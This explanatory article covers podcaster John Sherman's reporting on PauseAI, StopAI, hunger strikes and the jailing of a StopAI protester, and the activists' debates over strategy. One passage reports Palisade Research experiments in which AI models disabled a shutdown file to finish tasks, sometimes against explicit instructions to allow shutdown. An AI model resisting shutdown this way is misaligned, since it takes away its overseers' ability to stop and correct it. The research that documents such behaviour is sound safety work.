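# John Sherman's coverage of AI safety activists: PauseAI, StopAI and protests

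## Who is John Sherman, and which activists does he cover?

John Sherman is an American podcaster and former television reporter. Since October 2023, he has hosted *For Humanity*, a podcast about the risk that AI more capable than people escapes human control and kills everyone. Since 2024, he has devoted many episodes to activists who want companies to stop building such systems. They include the leaders of PauseAI, a volunteer movement that keeps its protests legal; the founders of StopAI, who were willing to break the law; and people who went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Sherman interviews and films these activists, but he has also lobbied with them and asked his listeners to support them, which makes his coverage hard to classify.

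### Television, marketing and a magazine article

Sherman made his name at WBAL-TV in Baltimore. A tip from a resident led him to a treatment plant in Centreville, Maryland, that was leaking up to hundreds of thousands of gallons of raw sewage into Chesapeake Bay. The town manager ran the plant, and the leak was hidden with falsified documents. In 2004 the story won a Peabody, one of the main prizes in American broadcasting. According to the citation, Peabody Awards' *Chesapeake Bay Pollution Investigation*, Sherman and his team traced the motive to planned housing developments, which would have strained the plant further while enriching people in city politics. The coverage helped put the housing on hold and contributed to the removal of officials. One of the photographers on the citation is Beau Kershaw, presumably the filmmaker of the same name who went with Sherman to a PauseAI conference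 in Brussels 22 years later.

The station's work on the bay ran for three years. In one case the state closed a company that had polluted drinking water, and Sherman told TVWeek that "finally the government stepped up and did what it should have done". This reflects a reporter's view that the authorities will act once people see what is wrong. The early podcast looks a lot like an attempt to do the same with a much bigger target, AI.

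After working in television, Sherman opened a company called Storyfarm and worked in commercial filmmaking and media campaigns. He came to AI as an outsider in March 2023, when he read an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had worked on AI safety for more than 20 years. Sherman told a friend who profiled him for Brockel Press that he was an optimist who loved technology, and that this one article had changed his view of the future more than he had thought possible. According to a pitch on Manifund, a site where people seek funding for projects, he is also trying to save the lives of his twins, who had just started college.

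### A podcast for people with no technical training

Sherman released a trailer for his podcast, For Humanity, on 25 October 2023 and the first full episode, "Please Look Up", five days later. The dates come from My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast For Humanity*, a directory that reprints the show's notes. The notes describe a podcast with "no tech background required". Sherman spent the second and third episodes on basic technical problems, and by the seventh, in December 2023, he was asking mothers what they thought about human extinction. Consistently Candid, a podcast he appeared on as a guest, likewise describes his aim as explaining AI safety to non-experts.

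Sherman has large ambitions for the show. In a March 2025 interview, he asked for $10 million from Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a wealthy nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Sherman believed that with the money he could get people on every street in America talking about extinction risk at dinner within six months.

The undated Manifund pitch gives the podcast more than 50,000 YouTube subscribers. By May 2025 it had more than 150,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's press release *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. The nonprofit had just hired Sherman, so its count isn't independent. Subscriber counts also don't measure how many people watch each episode. The notes to episode 54, which seem to have been copied from YouTube, list 3,893 views some days after its upload on 19 November 2024.

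In July 2025 Sherman announced the AI Risk Network, a group of five shows to which *For Humanity* now belongs.

### The argument he shares with the activists

The argument starts from what AI companies are trying to build: superintelligence, or AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks. Nobody knows how to ensure that such a system has goals people would accept (the alignment problem), and nobody can fully read what goes on inside one (the interpretability problem). A system far cleverer than its overseers could get around their limits, and if its goals left no room for people, they would be unable to stop it. Sherman likes to add a point about curiosity. According to the episode notes in the AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, he asked the filmmaker Daniel Roher in April 2026 why, if curiosity is at the core of intelligence, a system a million times smarter than people would tolerate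 their control. He put the chance of catastrophe at 75 to 80 percent, on a timeline of two to five years, compared with 75 percent in September 2024.

Many informed people reject this. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it in the Munk Debate, a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. Others accept only part of it. Roher told Sherman that such an intelligent system might just as well become a benevolent guide. Elena Schlossberg, who campaigns against data centres in Virginia, told him she could imagine AI ending mankind, but through mistakes made at great speed and scale, without self-awareness.

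Jon Bateman, who hosts a podcast for the Carnegie Endowment, suggested that more people probably see AI companies' talk of automating all human abilities as publicity for investors than take it at face value. Their doubt has become harder to defend. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, told Sherman in June 2026 that engineers who had used AI to help write code six months earlier were now running twenty AI agents at once.

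Ladish also presented some evidence on whether developers can control AI models. His team gave models a set of maths problems and, partway through, notified them that the computer was about to shut down. Models found the file that controlled the shutdown and disabled it so that they could finish. When the researchers plainly instructed them to allow the shutdown, models still rewrote the file in a meaningful share of runs. This supports the claim that developers can't fully control their systems. It falls far short of showing that a system would kill everyone, and Ladish himself said that current models don't yet appear to have strong long-term goals.

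### "Not journalism", and not opinion either

In December 2023 a disclaimer appeared in the show's notes: "This podcast is not journalism. But it's not opinion either." According to the disclaimer, the show "simply strings together the existing facts" to underscore that they probably lead to the death of everything alive. By August 2024 the notes also included the label "a long form public service announcement". By that November the whole passage was gone.

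The first version doesn't really work. LeCun and Sherman disagree about whether extinction is probable, so a show that exists to underscore that probability is offering an opinion, even if its facts are sound. "Public service announcement" is closer, because whoever makes one starts with the message and picks material that gets it across. But Sherman's credentials suggest journalism. His Peabody is mentioned a few lines below the disclaimer, and in June 2025 the notes reproduced in Play Podcasts' *For Humanity* described him as a "journalist & AI-risk communicator".

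As reporting, the episodes are good evidence of what an activist believes and how that activist explains it to a friendly host. They are weaker evidence that the activist is right, or of what happened at a protest when the company or the police give a different account. The maker of a public service announcement has no duty to put an accusation to the company and print the reply, as a newspaper reporter normally would.

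Some of the numbers need checking too. The notes to an October 2024 episode put public opposition to superintelligence at 60 to 80 percent without naming a poll. Since November 2023 many of the notes have also carried the claim that the makers of AI "openly admit" their work could kill everyone in as soon as two years. They don't name the person who gave that figure, and the two years have passed. ("As soon as" leaves plenty of room, of course.)

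Sherman is open about wanting the activists to succeed. From December 2024 to April 2025, most of the podcast's episode notes included requests for listeners to support both PauseAI and StopAI, next to links for donating to the podcast. When he retold the Munk Debate, he called LeCun and Mitchell "Team Kill Us", a name he made up. Still, he gives time to guests who disagree with him, such as Jad Tarifi, who runs a company that hopes to see trillions of AI-driven robots by 2035.

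For many episodes, the show's notes are the only written record that is easy to find. They are summaries meant to attract an audience, so a quotation from them may not match what people said on air.

### PauseAI, PauseAI US and StopAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. In the *Fortune* article *Pause AI and Stop AI*, Goldman (2026) traced the name to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. Meindertsma's volunteers held their first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and the movement has since opened local chapters in many countries. It wants developers to stop building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, until they can do so safely. When Meindertsma explained his case on Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development* (2024),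 the host asked whether development should stop "until we're sure we can do it safely". Maxime Fournes had taken over as chief executive of the global organisation by January 2026.

Holly Elmore founded and directs PauseAI US, a separate organisation. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In her Future of Life Institute profile, *Holly Elmore*, she connects animal welfare to AI by counting the safety of "every animal" as part of what is at stake. She wants an international treaty that pauses frontier AI development until there is representative oversight and a way to continue safely.

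Elmore also harshly criticizes safety researchers who take jobs at AI companies. She posted one word, "Sellout", when the researcher Joe Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, according to the profile *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry*.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started StopAI in 2024. Both had been active in PauseAI, but Elmore says she threw them out because they wanted to break the law. StopAI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. In April 2026, the group wrote that it had removed both founders in 2025. Goldman counted five people sharing the leadership.

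For now, the pause PauseAI wants and the permanent ban StopAI wants would have the same effect. Nobody has shown how to build superintelligence safely, so a pause that lasts until somebody does could run for decades. But if researchers produced a convincing method and a legitimate body approved it, PauseAI's condition would be met and development could start again, while a supporter of StopAI's ban would still oppose it. Somebody who would welcome superintelligence under the right safeguards can therefore join PauseAI in good conscience, but not StopAI.

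The groups also differ over methods. *Direct action* means pressing a demand at the target itself, for example with a picket, a blockade or a hunger strike, whether or not the act is legal. The narrower term *civil disobedience* means openly and nonviolently breaking a law as protest, and accepting arrest. A lawful picket outside an AI company is only direct action, while sitting in the company's doorway until the police come is both.

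PauseAI does the lawful kind and rules out the rest, and much of its work is more conventional still. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*

An attendee's account of a conference for the movement's volunteers describes sign-making, lobbying training, meetings and a protest. StopAI's founders wanted civil disobedience.

### Episodes with activists

Sherman's 2024 documentary *Near Midnight in Suicide City* includes an interview with Elmore, and he has also interviewed StopAI's founders. The episodes and notes below mark the main stages since then. Their dates come from My Podcast Data and Play Podcasts.

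- **8 October 2024, episode 48:** Elmore on why the movement against superintelligence is still small.
- **14 October 2024, trailer for episode 50:** an interview about forecasting, with an invitation in the notes to join StopAI.
- **19 December 2024, episode 56:** Sherman lobbies congressional staff in Washington with Felix De Simone and Louis Berman of PauseAI.
- **10 September 2025, episode 69:** two hunger strikers, Michael and Dennis, speak from outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters.
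- **31 January 2026, episode 78:** Fournes on burnout, strategy and why small protests matter.
- **15 March 2026:** PauseCon in Brussels, where Sherman debates Max Winga of the campaign group Control AI on whether to lead with extinction.
- **2 May 2026, episode 84:** Schlossberg on twelve years of fighting data centres in Virginia.

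## How has the podcast covered protests, arrests and hunger strikes?

StopAI began blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2024, and Sherman took an interest in the group at about the same time. Over the following year he interviewed its founders, made a film about activists in the city and spoke to two hunger strikers in London.

### The StopAI interview

The interview with StopAI's founders may well be episode 49, which is missing from the Play Podcasts listings. The listings go from episode 48, with Elmore, to the trailer for episode 50 six days later. But they also skip episodes 55 and 60, so the gap doesn't prove much, and they give no title or guest list that would confirm which episode it was.

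The guest in the trailer for episode 50 was Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, but its notes included an invitation to "learn more" and join StopAI. A week later, the notes to the full episode had a link to Metaculus in the same spot. Somebody had probably copied the previous episode's notes and forgotten to change the line. If so, the October invitation to join StopAI was meant for an interview with StopAI, where a link to the guests' website is normal, and it is weaker evidence of Sherman's own views than it seems.

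Stop AI's founders have explained outside the podcast why they accept arrest. In February 2025, Sam Kirchner told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that nobody can prove a system smarter than people will stay safe forever. He argued that people have driven many less intelligent species to extinction, and that a smarter system might do the same to people. Guido Reichstadter argued that people facing an imminent threat to their lives have a legal "right of necessity" to stop it by nonviolent direct action. Kirchner went further on a Stop AI event page, where he called blocking OpenAI a "legal and moral obligation".

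They also wanted a trial. They admitted blocking the company's business and said they were going to court to draw attention to their cause. StopAI expected the trial to be the first where a jury of ordinary people would be asked about extinction from AI. On this view, being arrested is useful because charges give the defendants a chance to make their case in court.

### A film about San Francisco

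Sherman's feature-length documentary *Near Midnight in Suicide City* was out by 6 December 2024. In it he travels to San Francisco to meet people who have devoted themselves to warning about AI, and to see where companies are building it. In a forum post of the same name, Colbourn (2024) traced the film's title to the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close scientists think the world is to catastrophe, and to the "suicide race" to build AI that matches people.

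Goldman reported that Elmore appeared with a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". The sign doesn't mention the pause she campaigns for, and it would have suited a StopAI protest equally well.

Colbourn recommended the film for friends and family with no background in the subject and called it "at times emotionally raw". He thought that effective altruists (people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good) treat the risk too much as an intellectual matter, and that fear and anger can move people to do something practical. He is sympathetic to the activists and has a pause symbol in his username, but his description of what Sherman was attempting is still useful. The film would not help a viewer judge whether the activists are right.

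### Two hunger strikes

In September 2025 Reichstadter stopped eating outside the San Francisco headquarters of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, Zhou (2025) described him as a 45-year-old who had put a 20-year career in the jewellery business on hold to warn people about AI. He had left two teenage children in Miami because, he told KQED, he wanted to guarantee them a future.

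He demanded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge that AI could end humanity, and call for an end to AI development. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he heard nothing from Amodei in 30 days and gave up when, as he put it, his "body was beginning to shut down".

The strike inspired Michael and Dennis to begin their own outside Google DeepMind in London. According to the notes to episode 69, they joined Sherman "from outside" the building, so he seems to have interviewed them remotely. They wanted frontier AI development paused, and technology leaders such as Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to commit publicly to slowing down. These demands were closer to PauseAI's position than to that of the StopAI founder who had inspired them.

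Sherman released the episode while the two men were still fasting, so its notes don't cover how the strike ended. They list big technology companies' response to public concern as a topic, but don't mention any reply from DeepMind.

The notes admiringly describe the strikes as "one of the most striking acts of activism in the AI debate" and compare them with earlier social movements that brought about change. They include requests for listeners to sign a petition for AI safety laws, follow the Center for AI Safety on X, and visit a campaign website, but no suggestion that anyone else go on hunger strike.

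A hunger strike on a public pavement needn't break any law, so an interviewer can admire it without taking a position on civil disobedience.

### Why the activists split over the law

On the sixteenth day of his strike, Reichstadter explained his approach in an interview published as *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, one part of which is headed "Courage, not rational argument". He said he had talked to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and that many agreed at once that AI would end up killing everyone. If he is right, more explaining won't achieve much, because people already believe the argument and still do nothing.

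His model was Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, when civil rights leaders sent schoolchildren to march against segregation. He said police arrested 5,000 of them. He argued that the arrests changed how the whole country saw segregation, got the attention of the national government and "led directly" to the Civil Rights Act.

The Birmingham marches are good evidence that mass arrests can change public opinion, though "directly" is too strong, since the law took another year and a lot of other campaigning. They are weaker evidence that StopAI's arrests would do the same. Thousands of people marched in Birmingham, while StopAI consisted mostly of a few people who had once shared a house in West Oakland. Birmingham's police turned dogs and fire hoses on children in front of cameras, which showed viewers the injustice the marchers were protesting. Viewers learn nothing about whether superintelligence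 is dangerous when they see San Francisco's police remove someone from a doorway. The children were also defying the segregation they wanted abolished, whereas StopAI doesn't object to trespassing laws.

Elmore stays within the law partly on principle, and she described her own lobbying and demonstrations to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means". She also does so to keep control of PauseAI's message. PauseAI vets its volunteers and closely controls what it says so that nobody associates it with extreme views. When a group's members get arrested, the police, the prosecutor and the press shape much of its message. That would be a serious problem for an organisation that wants governments to sign a treaty and has to get meetings with legislators first.

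The two sides seem to disagree about whether breaking the law is legitimate and whether it works, more than about how much time is left. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who joined StopAI's blockades, said in November 2025 that she and the founders believed in "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". With so little time, a criminal record matters less and slow persuasion looks hopeless. But Elmore, who expelled the founders, shares their alarm. She also presses activists to see the timeline as urgent, according to a critic of both groups whom Goldman interviewed.

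### From a chained door to a jail sentence

Reichstadter said StopAI's blockades took place between October 2024 and February 2025. The one that led to a conviction was on Saturday, 22 February 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed. He passed a steel chain through the handles of the company's front door and locked it, and the protesters sat down in front.

OpenAI called the police anyway. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When the protesters refused, the police cited them and cut the chain.

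The case moved slowly, and StopAI used the delay to seek testimony from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In November 2025 a member of the defence team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, which made national news. Altman's lawyers fought the subpoena, and a court quashed it in December.

On 21 November a judge issued a warrant for Kirchner, one of the defendants, who had missed a hearing and then disappeared. On 4 December police arrested Reichstadter, another defendant, outside OpenAI for allegedly breaking an order to stay away. He was still in jail without bond the next day.

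That left Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, as the first StopAI member to stand trial in the city. About 20 supporters, most in red, came to a press conference at City Hall on the day she was due in court. One speaker, David Krueger, an AI professor and recent guest on *For Humanity*, urged people to take nonviolent direct action immediately. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came, which Kaufmyn blamed partly on the short notice.

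Reichstadter was also there. Gazetteer SF called him the best-known activist "currently affiliated" with StopAI, but the group said in April 2026 that it had removed him the year before, so either the removal was incomplete or he had come back.

Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. This defence suits StopAI because it makes the danger of AI relevant to a trespassing case. But it's difficult to win, because courts generally require that the harm was imminent and that the defendant had no reasonable lawful way to prevent it. Kaufmyn could have joined PauseAI, lobbied Congress or moved to the pavement when the officers suggested it. It would also be hard to argue that chaining the door of an empty office on a Saturday prevented any harm.

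In June 2026, the jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. According to ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli report whose title means "First in the World", the jurors weren't persuaded that the fear of superintelligence justified breaking the law. The District Attorney's announcement doesn't mention a necessity defence, so it's unclear whether the judge let the jurors consider one. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, took the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end", though these protesters had been sitting in front of a locked door.

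Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August. ynet and Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reported a 14-day sentence, while IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported seven days. A court also barred her from coming within 20 yards of OpenAI's offices, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She said she would keep organising from her cell.

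Several outlets reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Reichstadter had already spent at least a night in the same jail the previous December, so it is safer to say she was the first to serve a sentence. Neither founder had stood trial in San Francisco when a judge sentenced her. Goldman reported in April 2026 that Kirchner was still missing.

Human Rights Research's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* called on authorities not to punish peaceful activists disproportionately. Two weeks in jail for a sit-in at a closed office is arguably harsh. But the police had offered the protester a place a few feet away to make the same protest, so her case is a poor example of the state silencing an opinion.

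The jail sentence drew more publicity than the trial. Only one local reporter came to a press conference in the spring, but by August the case had been covered in Britain and Israel, and Kaufmyn had been interviewed from jail on the national programme Democracy Now!. This partly supports Reichstadter's theory that people pay attention when somebody accepts punishment. Kaufmyn's message was less focused than StopAI's demand for a permanent ban on superintelligence. She warned that AI may kill everyone, but she also blamed it for surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and killings in Gaza. A listener could agree with most of her list without supporting the ban.

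### How far does Sherman support direct action?

Sherman clearly supports protest, but it is harder to tell whether he supports breaking the law, because most of the evidence is a single line in the show's notes.

The notes to eight episodes from December 2024 to April 2025 carried appeals for PauseAI and StopAI. In the first, Sherman lobbied in Washington with PauseAI. Four of the eight came out after the February blockade, when police cut the chain off OpenAI's door. The last, published two months after the blockade, was an interview with a seventh-grader, his mother and his teacher.

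None of those notes included a call to join a blockade or risk arrest, and a link can stay in a template after people have stopped thinking about it, as the trailer for episode 50 suggests. But by December StopAI had been blocking doors for two months and was known for it. Sherman had interviewed its founders, so he can hardly have thought he was sending his listeners to another lobbying group.

Both appeals disappeared from the notes in May 2025, when he joined the Center for AI Safety, and they didn't return after he launched the AI Risk Network. His new job may explain the change, although the notes also changed format at the same time. In June he included a statement on violence in episode 66, which the notes summarise as "Violence is never OK. Full stop." That rules out attacks on people but leaves his view of civil disobedience unclear, since StopAI also describes its blockades as nonviolent.

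For at least four months, Sherman seems to have been willing to promote a group that broke the law peacefully, while taking part only in legal activism himself. He also treated PauseAI and StopAI as parts of one movement, which Elmore had refused to do.

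## How do the activists on the podcast think they can win?

In episode 48, released in October 2024, Sherman and Elmore discussed why the movement to stop superintelligence was still so small when polls suggested that most people opposed building it. Elmore and later guests, including a communications strategist and a former tobacco lobbyist, gave different answers, and Sherman has changed his own plans over that time.

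### Elmore's answer: the movement started in the wrong place

According to the episode's notes on Play Podcasts, the "roots" of the AI safety movement had a lot to do with it. Elmore's later interviews suggest she meant that the movement began among researchers and effective altruists, many of whom know people at the AI companies or go on to work there. Shapira's chapter list for *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers* includes "Anthropic Took Over EA" (effective altruism), followed by her "beefs" with an Anthropic co-founder, two of its employees and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

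One of those employees is Joe Carlsmith, whom Elmore called a sellout. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* recounts that he had worked at Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy, so he moved from a grantmaker to a company racing to build AI. Elmore seems to argue that nobody can organise the public against companies where the movement's own experts hope to work.

The usual reply is that somebody will build these systems anyway, so it's better if careful people are involved. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, gave Sherman some evidence for both sides. He said many people at the companies care about getting it right, but the incentives reward speed even when employees are worried, which supports Elmore's position. But Ladish left and now publishes embarrassing experiments on AI models, and he pointed to Daniel Kokotajlo, who reportedly gave up a large amount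 of equity to speak freely. A movement that rejects everyone who takes a job at an AI company will find it harder to recruit people like them.

Elmore's explanation also doesn't account for why PauseAI is still small, even though it was an attempt to escape those origins by going straight to the public.

### What the polls measure

The figure in episode 48 was 60 to 80 percent, and by 2026 Sherman was using the top of that range. The notes to his Brussels episode include the phrase "80% public support" but don't make clear what the support is for. In April, he and Roher discussed polling that showed roughly 80 percent agreement about the risk.

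That number comes from an October 2025 Gallup poll. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, the poll found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed down. Someone can want those rules and still look forward to superintelligence, so the poll shows broad support for regulation but not that four in five people want to stop superintelligence or expect it to kill them.

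The essay also cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, which runs communications campaigns about AI risk. The survey found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67 to 36 percent in two years. One organisation's trend is weak evidence that people have stopped worrying, but it's a reason not to treat the 80 percent figure on extinction as settled.

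Even a perfect poll would leave most of the puzzle unsolved, because agreeing with a pollster takes almost no effort. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The essay compares the two directly, which is a bit unfair, since signing a petition is much easier than going to a march. But so many residents have also turned up to town halls on data centres that officials had to move the meetings outdoors.

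The essay also describes better evidence, a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab. The researchers had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. These look like relative scores, since the top harm scored exactly 100, so 14 wouldn't mean that 14 percent of people acted. The trial included a real petition, which more than a quarter of participants signed. It can't show what turns a reader into someone who volunteers for years, and small movements depend heavily on such people.

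In the Roher episode, Sherman suggested that most people already understand the risk but feel powerless, in which case they need to see somebody win.

### Lobbying Congress

In December 2024 Sherman went to Washington with Felix De Simone and Louis Berman of PauseAI to lobby House and Senate staff for AI regulation. He recounts the trip in episode 56. The plan depends on staff hearing from people they would otherwise never meet, and PauseAI trains volunteers to lobby them repeatedly. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account, lists their requests: a treaty between the United States and China to halt frontier AI, public statements from politicians on extinction risk, and support for a bill called the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

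Lobbying politicians does seem to work, slowly. Gould, a maths teacher who volunteers for PauseAI in Australia, wrote that emailing politicians and sometimes meeting them was shifting their thinking on extinction, though "way too gradually!" In Britain, a three-person team at Control AI persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back safety measures publicly. However, the British government's AI bill has stalled.

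The companies have far more people lobbying Congress than the activists do. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts 3,570 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States and a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It also cites a study of nearly 1,800 policy questions, which found that the wishes of average citizens had almost no independent effect on American policy. The essay argues that lobbyists do best while an issue is technical and obscure, and that money counts for less once the issue starts deciding elections. If this is right, three people visiting congressional offices can't do much until a lot of voters care, and the activists have to work out what would make those voters care.

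### Extinction first, or jobs and children first?

At PauseCon in Brussels, Sherman and Max Winga of Control AI debated whether activists should talk about extinction directly or start with harms that people can already see. Sherman released the recording in March 2026.

The episode's notes don't identify who took which side. Winga most likely argued for extinction, since his organisation uses that argument with politicians and he had given a speech called "A Stark Warning About Extinction", which Sherman used to recommend in his notes. Sherman most likely argued for present harms, since the notes list data centres and "financial pain" among the strategies they discussed.

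In 2023 Sherman's notes, reprinted by My Podcast Data, promised a show that "focuses solely on the threat of human extinction from AI". The show's general description still includes a similar line, but in December 2025 the journalist Jacob Ward argued on the show that talking only about extinction alienates the public. Two months later Sherman interviewed a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

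Two other guests argued for starting with present harms. One of them, Maxime Fournes of PauseAI, said in episode 78 that job losses, young people's mental health and disruption to communities could be "on-ramps" to the larger worry. A parent who learns that a company can't make its chatbot reliably safe for children may start to wonder what else the company can't control. Fournes also defended small protests and argued that the movement needs to build public pressure as well as write policy papers.

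Philip Trippenbach, the Seismic Foundation's strategy director, went further in episode 82. He spent a decade in journalism at the CBC and BBC and another in communications for global brands, and he thinks AI safety people have been wrong to look down on advertising. He argued that campaigners should divide the public into groups and address what each group cares about. Google searches about AI and jobs, children or suicide have overtaken searches about AI and extinction, and he suggested that "this isn't fair" may move more people than "we're all going to die". His foundation does this kind of work, so he has a stake in the conclusion, but the British trial supports it.

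Activists who recruit people through other issues risk losing them once those issues are settled. Someone who joins over electricity bills may be satisfied when the company pays its own bill, and someone worried about children may be satisfied with an age limit, but neither measure slows the race to superintelligence. Gould estimated that about half of the people who join PauseAI in Australia care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances, and he saw a real danger of the group becoming a general anti-AI organisation. Its volunteers therefore keep their core message to politicians and journalists on extinction, and return to it when someone raises data centres.

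Different audiences may explain much of the disagreement. Control AI succeeded with politicians, to whom a small team can explain the whole argument in person, while the British trial tested members of the public. Fournes also seems to adapt his message to his audience. He talks about jobs to reach the public, but he asked members of the European Parliament to support a pause in developing superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. Raising one concern doesn't necessarily weaken the other. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, also cited in the essay, found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms.

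Sherman hasn't dropped the extinction argument either. When he interviewed the Virginia campaigner Elena Schlossberg in May 2026, he spent part of the episode explaining it to her, and she hadn't heard it laid out that way before. He then asked how people would react if he spent ten minutes explaining it at one of her data centre meetings. She thought it would open their eyes. That's encouraging for Sherman, but she is one sympathetic guest, and he hadn't yet tried the argument on people who had come to a meeting to complain about noise.

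### A tobacco lobbyist's advice

Sherman turned against relying on laws rather suddenly. In September 2025, the notes to his hunger strike episode still included a call for listeners to "demand AI safety laws". In October he interviewed Alex Bores, a New York legislator with a bill to regulate frontier AI. In December he interviewed Congressman Bill Foster, and they discussed why Congress can't respond fast enough. Episode 77, in January 2026, was called "Why Laws, Treaties, and Regulations Won't Save Us from AI".

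The guest was Peter Sparber, who knows from experience how an industry beats a regulator. In the 1980s he was a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the American cigarette companies' trade body, where he fought restrictions on smoking at work. He then opened his own lobbying firm. According to SourceWatch's *Peter G. Sparber*, the firm advised the institute in 1993 to stop the public sympathising with restaurant workers exposed to secondhand smoke, by encouraging third parties to present the workers as a health threat.

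Sparber told Sherman that AI companies are following the same strategy. An industry can weaken a bill, delay its enforcement and win over the regulator without winning the argument, and it needs only money, time and political cover to do so. His alternative is to make unsafe AI bad for business. Lawsuits, nervous investors, local opposition and safety standards set by outside bodies would all give executives a financial reason to be careful. By March Sherman was calling this the "winning state".

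Some recent evidence supports Sparber's pessimism. The European Union has delayed and cut back parts of its AI Act, and lobbying in Washington helped shelve even a voluntary disclosure scheme.

But Sparber's own career is an awkward example, because the tobacco industry eventually lost many of these fights. Much of the United States now bans smoking in restaurants. The lobbyists delayed such laws for decades but didn't stop them permanently. The difference may not matter much to Sherman, because he expects catastrophe within two to five years, and a law that arrives in twenty would be useless. Someone who expects catastrophe later should find the history of tobacco more hopeful than Sparber does.

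The tobacco industry also spent money fighting commercial pressure. SourceWatch describes a Tobacco Institute programme that Sparber worked on, which aimed to attack insurers and undermine the discounts they gave non-smokers. Those discounts are the kind of financial incentive he now recommends.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, disputes the comparison with cigarette companies. Those companies responded to the threat of regulation by casting doubt on the evidence and calling for more research, while AI companies, he argues, fill the debate with talk of possible future dangers. This doesn't refute Sparber on lobbying, since companies can exaggerate a future danger while fighting a current law. It is a bigger problem for Sherman, who has often cited AI companies' own warnings as evidence that the danger is real.

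### Saying no to data centres

Schlossberg has been making the data centre business more expensive since 2014, when Amazon proposed a campus in Prince William County, Virginia, that needed a new transmission line. The utility could take residents' land and then charge them for the line. Her coalition showed that 97 percent of the line's power would go to Amazon and drafted a policy to make the company pay. The coalition lost the first round but won after about four years.

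She argues that companies make different decisions when they have to pay their own bills, and that the industry has too much debt to absorb the cost easily. Her advice for slowing AI down was "to say no", and communities all over the country are doing that. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports more than 800 local groups in 49 states and over $156 billion of construction that they stalled in 2025.

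Sherman thinks people stay at home because they feel powerless, and he sees these victories as an answer to that. He told Ladish in June 2026 that when a town in Indiana or New Jersey stops one of the world's largest companies, it becomes harder to believe the public can't do anything. He had also visited Holly Ridge, Louisiana, where about 2,000 mostly elderly people live beside a data centre he compared in size to Manhattan, and found it overwhelmingly sad.

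Local opposition to data centres has clear limits as a way to stop superintelligence. Schlossberg's coalition won its fight but did not halt construction in Prince William County, which now has roughly 130 data centres and plans for another 130. A company that loses in one town can try another. Jon Billow, whose firm installs power equipment in data centres, told Sherman that shortages already put the industry roughly five to seven years behind its promises, so some of the projects residents block would have been late anyway. That episode also raised the question of whether developers need new data centres to reach dangerous AI. The existing ones may be enough if AI can improve its own software.

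### Can activists manage without laws?

Most of the pressure Sparber recommends depends on the law. Investors worry about lawsuits because courts can order companies to pay. Schlossberg's coalition fought over who should pay under the rules for public utilities. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* argues that people who have given up on legislation propose weak replacements for proper liability, and that companies care about class actions and actual punishment. It adds that the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have all passed laws governing AI in the past three years, and that rival powers agreed on nuclear treaties at the height of the Cold War. None of those AI laws stops anyone from building superintelligence, but they make it hard to argue that regulation is impossible.

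Sparber's plan can get around part of the objection, because companies can sometimes be held liable under existing law. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive product design that had harmed a child, and thousands of similar cases are pending. Activists could bring suits like these against AI companies even if Congress does nothing. But Congress could also shield the companies from such suits, so someone would still have to lobby to prevent that.

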